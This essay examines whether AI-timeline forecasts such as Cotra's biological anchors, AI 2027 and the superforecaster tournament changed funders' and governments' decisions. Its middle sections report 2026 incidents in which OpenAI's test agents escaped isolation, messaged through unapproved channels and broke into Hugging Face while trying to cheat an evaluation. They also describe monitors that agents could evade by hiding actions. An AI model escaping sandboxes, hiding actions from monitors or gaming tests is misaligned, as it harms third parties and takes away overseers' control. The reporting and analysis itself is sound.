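| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

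The 2027 in the scenario's title was a mode, the single most likely year. A mode can be earlier than a median when a forecaster thinks AGI might come soon but also allows for a long delay. Several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, which made Kokotajlo's forecast appear to move by three years between April and November, when his median had moved by two. Lifland's median moved by four years but got less attention.

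The team had disclosed its uncertainty from the start. It did so in a footnote on the scenario's front page, and the co-author's launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Krishnan's complaint is therefore unfair if he meant that they had promised AGI in 2027. But they put the year in the title and the qualification in a footnote, and few busy officials read footnotes. Kokotajlo later thought that *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title. (How accurate the scenario was is a separate question from what its readers were told.)

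The revision was also a small test of Marcus's claim about national policy. If Washington had been racing because it expected AGI in 2027, a later date should have changed its policy. Trump did approve H200 chip sales to China a few weeks after Kokotajlo's post, but Sullivan's explanation, that Trump wanted a deal, accounts for the approval without any forecast. Officials otherwise kept promoting American AI.

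### From prediction to proposals

The next scenario from Kokotajlo's team was a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*. In July 2026 the team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The plan depends on an international agreement and would give the public access to advanced models that companies now use only for internal testing.

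Kokotajlo didn't expect governments to adopt the plan immediately. He predicted that an American president would one day panic about AI, and hoped people would already be discussing the plan by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. The history of DNA screening suggests that having a proposal ready can help.

He had a chance to make his case to Congress on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that he saw about a 50% chance of companies fully automating AI research by the end of 2028. He used the Hugging Face attack throughout to explain the danger, and made two requests:

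- Companies should be far more open about their work. Outside investigators had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises.
- OpenAI and Anthropic should move computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that each spends about half of its compute on it, and suggested a share such as 10%.

The second request would cut research compute to a fifth. If the companies' total compute kept doubling every year, research would regain its old level in a little over two years, so the limit would gain only a little time. The senators had invited a forecaster and heard a specific forecast, which counts as *read*. But they were meeting after a real attack, and we can't tell from the hearing how much the forecast influenced them and how much the attack did.

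### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

Two days before the hearing, Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and scientists from leading AI companies had published a warning to policymakers, including heads of government. In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they described how years of AI progress could happen in months. A few thousand people now do the most advanced AI research. If AI systems could do all of it, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those copies would build better systems, which would do still better research.

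Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up the next. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the last. The next three would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would be finished within two years of the start. If research instead gets harder as fast as the AIs doing it improve, every generation takes 12 months and there is no explosion. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors thought preliminary evidence favoured a large acceleration, but acknowledged that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

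Some of the paper's evidence came from AI companies. Anthropic had reported that in August, AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Outsiders couldn't check that figure, which is one reason the group asked for compulsory reporting. The co-authors included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, writing in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the paper (2026). They wanted governments to place auditors inside the leading companies, limit how fast capabilities grow, and gain the power to stop high-stakes experiments. They also wanted emergency plans ready before an intelligence explosion began.

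Olson (2026), in *Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported the warning on the day it came out. There is much less evidence of a response from governments. Trump had made his remark about extinction earlier that month, so it wasn't a reply. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies came the day after the paper, too soon for the paper to be a likely cause. Amodei had committed Anthropic to outside evaluators two weeks before, so that idea was already in circulation, perhaps partly through Clark, his co-founder. In November, when Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' warnings that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, no government had publicly given the September paper as a reason for a decision.

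One of the group's proposals was that governments require companies to report what share of their AI research is automated. Few people outside the field had thought of regulating that number before 2026, so if a law included this requirement, and it was added to drafts after September, that would be better evidence of the group's influence than another official expressing concern.

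## When did events move decisions that forecasts had not?

Like some earlier warnings, the September 2026 paper achieved less than its signatories wanted. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training, and none did. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to prevent AI catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. Companies did pause some training in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

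### The pause that no company took

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published eight days after GPT-4's release, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for leading developers to limit the growth of compute used for new models. The letter replied, "That point is now." OpenAI had not said how to tell when that point had come, so the signatories had no agreed test to appeal to.

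The pause requested in the letter was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says it did not cover other AI research or existing products. But the FAQs set the limit at models "larger than GPT-4", while the letter had said "more powerful". OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a rival could not easily have checked whether its next model was larger. Any company that paused alone would also have lost ground to the others.

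These problems could have defeated the proposal even if every company had accepted the forecast behind it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk only ten weeks later. They gave up very little by signing, whereas each would have lost six months of progress in a pause.

### Newsom's veto

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a new state board to oversee them. State senator Scott Wiener defended his bill by saying "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill.

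Governor Gavin Newsom accepted Wiener's premise. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. His objections were to the bill's design:

- By covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system.
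- It was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom's last objection sounds like a request for more forecasting, though he didn't say what analysis would satisfy him. Epoch AI and others had already published trends in training compute, but there was much less evidence about when a model becomes dangerous.

His later decisions suggest that better forecasts would not have saved the bill. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, so the threshold can't have been a decisive objection. The two bills differ more in their requirements. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no safety standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

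*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had strongly resisted SB 1047. Newsom began his veto message by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The burden on an important local industry probably mattered more to him than any gap in the evidence.

### ChatGPT as a common cause

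Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were already public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and MIRI turned from research to policy.

By January 2024, the forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo also both expected AGI sooner than they had in 2021. Their shorter timelines may not have caused the new policies, because ministers could try ChatGPT themselves and be startled by it without knowing the forecasts. GPT-4 came out four months after ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate.

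ChatGPT's release cannot explain decisions made before November 2022. Forecasts probably influenced Open Philanthropy's priorities in 2016 and the US decision to restrict AI chip exports in October 2022. In both cases, a few people who already believed the forecast could make the decision or brief the person who did. Passing a law requires many more people to agree, and ChatGPT gave them all the same evidence at once.

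The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the new policies better than their details. For example, American health officials had drafted broader guidance on DNA screening before the release. Forecasts may also have contributed to ChatGPT's development. Research on scaling laws gave developers reason to expect larger models to work better, which made it easier to justify paying for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

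In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models escaped their isolated environment, communicated through channels OpenAI had not approved and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test. On 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified OpenAI as the source, Hugging Face wrote that the attack "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting," as KQED reported.

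OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July, fixed some of the weaknesses and let the evaluations resume. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The attack on Hugging Face began about six weeks after the team's first observations, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations only after a security alert on 19 July.

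The table sorts the decisions that followed by the kind of reason behind them.

| Month (2026) | Decision | Reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools | The attack | Incident |
| August | OpenAI discloses a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning and keeps its largest planned run on hold | The attack, and early evidence about the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Incident and test result |
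| August | Anthropic discloses that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments | Breaches by its own models | Incident, judging by the sequence |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Incident |
| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Test result |
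| September | Six companies sign a White House accord | A preference for self-policing over regulation | None of the three |

The August halt applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the halt: the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It adds that rapid progress in OpenAI's internal research had made the work more urgent. This was a secondary reason, and the closest any of these companies came to citing a forecast. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

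The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August, Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and said the riskier training environments had been idle for several weeks.

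OpenAI paused training in September after another escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get online. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, an incident prompted the pause. OpenAI moved training and evaluation into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found new flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart three weeks later.

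The Press Trust of India dated the September escape to the 20th, so this pause lasted at most 11 days. Including the two-week halt in August, one company paused for less than four weeks in total, whereas the 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause at every laboratory.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI held the model back over a test result, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. But the company may have taken that result more seriously because of its agents' attack in July. Without records of its release decisions from before the attack, we can't tell whether it would have held back the same model a year earlier.

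### A voluntary accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). It has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

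The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems, which is what happened in July, so the incidents probably influenced the accord's contents. The administration gave a different reason for the accord's form. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

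After the attack, the White House chose to let companies police themselves rather than impose stricter rules. In June, a month before the attack, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before their release. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities. The order suggests that officials could act on a measured ability before anyone had suffered an attack.

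Some of the federal pressure on AI companies may not have been a response to the attack. Baker Botts says pressure from federal agencies grew after the summer's breaches, and mentions the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies. But the news site Axios reported in September that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, in which case the disclosure can't have caused it.

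Since October the government has begun to put the accord into practice. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton said its first meeting had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Officials asked for the risk assessment after the event.

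CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House and the companies set deadlines for the accord on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date too. With deadlines, outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor, which was hard to do before.

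### Did earlier plans help?

Forecasts could have affected decisions in 2026 without anyone citing them, because they had persuaded companies to write thresholds and emergency plans in advance. OpenAI used some plans, while others failed.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold triggered extra safeguards on 7 August, when the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, along with its strictest security. In a 28 July update to its disclosure of the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The restrictions on Astra were therefore not simply a response to the attack, although the attack may have made OpenAI more cautious about unclear evidence.

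OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight, so the version it had in early July might have done worse. Because the system already existed, OpenAI could extend it within weeks, and did so even though monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored models.

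OpenAI's emergency plan worked less well. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that lists employee reports as one way to detect a problem. Employees saw the agents' messages that month, yet the evaluations continued. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Because of the incident, it also added a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

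The same framework shows a gap in OpenAI's risk modelling. Its tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as evading detection or completing long projects. In July many agents pooled their work, and OpenAI concluded that this made them far more capable than any one agent. A test of a single model could easily have missed that danger. OpenAI knew the tiers were immature and had labelled most of them exploratory.

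Outside investigators were also ready. One was METR, which OpenAI credits with first proposing responsible scaling policies. METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the attack within six weeks of OpenAI tracing it to its agents. In October they reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

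Any company that found its software attacking a third party would probably have shut it down, even without a theory of AI risk, so the July stoppage is poor evidence that earlier modelling helped. The measures for Astra are better evidence, because ordinary security practice doesn't require a company to restrict a model for what it might be able to do.

Laws written before the attack helped least. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but at a hearing on 10 August a California emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer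 in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Investigators may need the information in a report before they can establish that an incident meets these conditions.

Legislators had planned for a catastrophe but not for a smaller incident that could warn of one. A rule based on where companies deploy their systems, as Newsom had suggested in 2024, might not have covered it either, because the attack came from an internal test.

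In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called the attack a "warning shot" and asked companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). The attack most likely explains OpenAI's change of position, but the company may also want rules that bind its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that protects them from competition.

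## Can a wrong forecast still improve a decision?

OpenAI's risk modelling missed the danger of many agents working together, but it still led the company to restrict Astra. Similarly, a forecast that is wrong about when transformative AI will arrive can still lead a funder to a better choice. A forecast's usefulness depends on what somebody would have done without it, so even an accurate one can change nothing.

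### What a report is worth

Suppose a safety programme costs 1 unit of money and returns benefits worth 20 units if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, but nothing otherwise. Its expected net value is 20 times the probability of arrival, minus 1, so it is worth funding if the probability is above 5%.

A funder who believes the probability is 3% would reject the programme, but would fund it if a report persuaded them that the probability was 10%. The table shows the value of following a report, where the "right" estimate is the best one the evidence supports.

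| Report moves the estimate | Effect on the choice | Value if the new estimate is right | Value if the old estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3% to 10% | Reject becomes fund | +1 | −0.4 |
| From 10% to 30% | None | 0 | 0 |
| From 10% to 3% | Fund becomes reject | +0.4 | −1 |

In the first row, the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so the funder doesn't need to be convinced by the report to act on it. The funder breaks even if there is a 29% chance that 10% is the right figure.

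A badly wrong report can also improve the decision. If the evidence supported 40% and the report gave 10%, the estimate would be too low by a factor of four, but a funder who followed it would still gain 7 units because both figures are above 5%.

The funder can do a similar calculation before paying for the report. Suppose its current estimate is 3%, it would trust the report, and it sees a 20% chance that the report's estimate will be 10% and an 80% chance that it will be 1.25%. These possible estimates have to average 3%, weighted by their chances, or the funder should already have changed its own. The funder would gain 1 unit if the report's estimate were 10%, while 1.25% would not change its decision, so the report is worth at most 0.2 units, a fifth of the cost of the programme.

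### Biological anchors against later data

Nobody can give Cotra's 2050 median a final score until transformative AI arrives or 2050 passes. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* still held a median of about 2045 because Cotra's definition of transformative AI was so demanding. But researchers can already check several of the inputs to her forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, draws on a report card that John Crox compiled for Davidson's version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures implied 10.7-fold growth. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model projected AGI in 2030.

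Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would become roughly 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about three times. She had used an old image classifier as evidence and expected slower progress on harder tasks. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks than on the classifier. She disclosed that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

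Astral Codex Ten concludes that one misjudged parameter can ruin an otherwise good model. In the simplified model given earlier, a second assumption, the limit on algorithmic improvement, matters just as much. If algorithms improve threefold a year but stop at a 100-fold improvement, the short-horizon date moves only from 2037 to 2036. Without that limit, it moves to 2029.

### The superforecasters' lower figures

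Cotra's model was more accurate about spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI and other possible sources of catastrophe. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of the compute requirement.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
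|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The two groups answered slightly different questions. For example, the superforecasters predicted the retail price of chips, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

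By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive run so far had already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024. It was still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025, and in 2022 she had become more doubtful herself that anyone would spend $1 billion by then. Cotra's figure was proportionally closer than the superforecasters' if the largest run cost more than about $190 million, ignoring the one-year difference between the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten calls her "pretty close" on how fast spending would grow, which is a weaker claim than saying the billion-dollar run happened on time.

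The superforecasters were closer on algorithms, since a threefold yearly improvement means the requirement halves about every eight months. But their question covered only image classification, so they may have been closer partly by luck.

Forecasters also did badly on the tournament's other AI questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

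Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend.

Accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. This is the most inconvenient result for funders, because they can't decide whether to believe Carlsmith's 5% or a much higher number by checking which side did better on the 38 questions.

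### Quick revisions and a scenario that ran fast

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the company Hypermind, with funding from Open Philanthropy, and these were also far too low. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Steinhardt said the forecasters had either been weak on AI or not tried hard enough, but that some very good AI specialists he used as a check were surprised too. Almost everyone initially underestimated progress on a benchmark of mathematics problems. The better forecasters adjusted quickly and were mostly well calibrated afterwards, meaning that events happened about as often as their probabilities implied.

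A funder can benefit from that kind of correction if it reviews its plans every year, but not if it has committed its whole budget for ten years based on the first forecast.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. In early 2026 its team reported in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the team called actual progress "surprisingly slow".

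At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it placed 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months, and its rapid takeoff would start at the end of 2027 instead of in January 2027. The team thought mid-2028 was more realistic because it expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a mean of 75% across individual predictions, but 7 of the 15 concerned compute, and the team wanted compute to count for less. The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. One exception was the gap between the leading American companies, which was two months at most, while the scenario had put its leading company three to nine months ahead.

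The team graded its own predictions, though it published them and the results in a spreadsheet. One reader pointed out that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about alignment this way until something goes wrong. Those claims matter more to a government than the benchmark scores, because the story's case for stopping depends on them.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky argues that a poor forecast doesn't necessarily mean a poor decision. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that predicting anything well takes a lot of work, so he often asks how little effort he can spend on a forecast and still decide well. He compared himself to a trader, who cares a lot about whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the risk, but much less about the full range of prices it might reach.

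He also distinguished actions that do well in many plausible futures from "brittle" ones that depend on a particular prediction. Across his range of 10% to 50% for 2036, the invented programme has an expected net value of 1 to 9 units, so a funder with his beliefs would fund it without needing a narrower range.

Shah made a related defence, arguing that between 2016 and 2020 nearly everyone acted as if AGI were a long way off, while Open Philanthropy put a lot of effort into the possibility that it wasn't. On this view, a forecast should be compared with what the funder would otherwise have believed, and a 2050 median looks much better against the superforecasters' answers than against the truth. Another participant said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually high investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. An investor can make money this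 way with an inaccurate forecast, as long as it is less wrong than the market's.

Shah accepted that biological anchors was weak in absolute terms, and a critic asked whether relying on it was therefore a mistake. The critic argued that people can produce weak arguments for any date, so hearing one should barely change anyone's mind, even if no better argument exists. Shah replied that someone with almost no information can reasonably learn a lot from a poor model. He thought it would be a mistake to adopt the model's probabilities wholesale, to stop looking for other arguments, or to do something that would be very harmful if the model were somewhat wrong.

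His last condition is the most useful test of whether a decision is robust. Funding research that turns out to be early wastes some money, but closing a research programme because AI seems 40 years away could do much more harm if AI arrives in ten.

Karnofsky was judging his own decisions, and almost any decision can look robust in hindsight. His 2016 posts strengthen his case because he wrote them before he knew how the forecast would turn out, and in them he named the belief that would have changed his ranking.

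### When the date does harm

A funder can be right to fund a programme and still spend too little on it. Suppose the invented programme could expand, and that a second unit of spending would return 8 units if transformative AI came within 20 years, while a third would return 4. The second unit is worth spending if the probability of transformative AI in that period is above 12.5%, and the third if it is above 25%.

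A funder whose estimate is 10% therefore buys one unit, and a funder whose estimate is 30% buys three. If 30% is right, the first funder has made a good decision but missed another 1.6 units of net benefit, about a quarter of the total available. The report that moved the estimate from 10% to 30% looked worthless when the only choice was yes or no, but here it changes how much the funder buys. Karnofsky's defence is therefore more convincing about whether to work on AI risk than about how much to spend on it.

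*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and claims that Cotra's report "probably made the EAs' [effective altruists'] policies worse". The post doesn't identify a policy that a shorter median timeline would have changed. A participant in the earlier discussion defended the report, arguing that many effective altruists then expected even longer timelines, that Cotra's footnotes mentioned advisers who expected shorter ones, and that she moved her own median to 2040 after only two years. If that is right, the report may have shortened many readers' timelines.

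Forecasts that predict AI advances too early cause different problems. Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, and that this would hurt "more cooperative actors". If the year passes without a dramatic change, officials may trust the next warning less, even if it comes from someone who never gave a date. Another participant thought the title would matter little, because nobody will complain about the year if AI is advancing dramatically by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have helped if it isn't. A third argued that people who believe in short timelines should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them later.

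A forecast that AI will arrive soon can also lead some readers to make worse decisions. The calculation above has one decision-maker, but companies, investors and governments all read published timelines. A funder might respond with another safety grant worth 1 unit, while a government might try to build AI before China does. Vice President Vance's reaction to *AI 2027* shows why the government response is a serious possibility, though his government was committed to racing China before he read it.

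Forecasters can avoid that problem by keeping their dates private, as the speakers at the 2018 talk did, but then nobody can check the dates afterwards. One participant suggested publishing a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but if the author later releases the document, anyone can confirm it hasn't changed.

### "I don't know" as an alternative

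Yudkowsky argues that admitting ignorance of the date is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". Length can make the problem worse. In *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, he argues that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report with equations and graphs, but the pages don't show whether the conclusion is correct.

The post explains why multiplying rough guesses can work. If each of five factors is wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one factor has no connection to the real question, estimating the other four carefully won't help. The post says Cotra's evolution anchor has this problem, because more than 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematode worms.

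A commenter on the post described how a forecaster can be useful without giving a number. In 2015 he had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so he told his managers about the spread and gave them a flowchart of possible developments, with a response to each. A funder could treat AI timelines the same way and plan what to do if a model automates most programming or if progress stalls for two years.

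This works for choices that the funder can postpone. For other choices, a funder who says "I don't know" still needs a probability, because rejecting the invented programme means acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if nobody writes the figure down. Yudkowsky also revealed something about his own expectations in 2017, when he made a half-serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. A participant who compared this with Cotra's median thought Yudkowsky would prove closer if AI capable of killing everyone arrived before about 2037, and Cotra closer if it arrived later. He considered the two outcomes almost equally likely.

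### How much more precision would buy

If every plausible estimate leads to the same choice, a better estimate has no value for that choice. Suppose a funder whose estimate is 10% commissions a report that might raise it to 30% or lower it to 6%. The funder will fund the first unit of the programme either way, so the report is worth nothing for that decision. If the report is instead equally likely to move the estimate to 17% or 3%, it is worth 0.2 units, because half the time it prevents a loss of 0.4 units.

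Hadshar's results show that a forecast's median can move a long way without changing a decision. The superforecasters' inputs made the model's median 40 years later, but still left a 20% chance of enough compute by 2050. A funder in 2020 who was willing to act on a 5% chance within 30 years would have acted on either version.

The definition of the event made more difference. When the institute asked superforecasters directly, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 but only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year. The first estimate would justify funding a programme that pays off if the event happens by 2070, but the second would not. Yet *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the same group's median date for "advanced AI", defined differently again, was 2060. A funder could learn more by working out which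 of these events its programme depends on than by refining the date of any one of them.

This reasoning can fail when the range of estimates is too narrow, because a plan that works across the whole range may not work if the actual outcome falls outside it. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought this overconfidence came from treating uncertain inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers.

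Precision also matters more when the choice depends on the date. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to make AI a priority, and a rough estimate of 10% was enough. A funder choosing between training students and urgent research, as in the earlier example, needs a more precise estimate.

### What funders report

Coefficient Giving seems to be in that position now. In Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), Muehlhauser called timelines "a key crux" for the organisation's AI grantmaking strategy. He said staff were updating their timelines analysis and often took its inputs from Epoch AI's reports. This seems to conflict with the claim that Open Philanthropy's earlier choices barely depended on its median forecast, unless the choices have changed as AI has come to seem closer.

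His remark is good evidence that the grantmaker used the data in its analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis changed a grant. It also comes from a survey in which Epoch AI asked people who benefit from its work how the work had helped them. Another respondent, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, said that a report based on Epoch AI's data had informed conversations with senior German policymakers, but he didn't identify a decision that changed as a result.

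The impact report also counts 107 notable mentions in media and reports, 13 commissioned projects and consultations, and 987,000 website users. These counts could all double without any decision changing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey of predictions about that year with what happened, which measures the forecasts' accuracy but not whether they changed decisions.

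Coefficient Giving could measure how the new timelines analysis affects its grants with little effort. Before staff see the analysis, they could write down the budget they would propose without it and the median date that would make them change that budget. They could then compare it with the budget they adopt.
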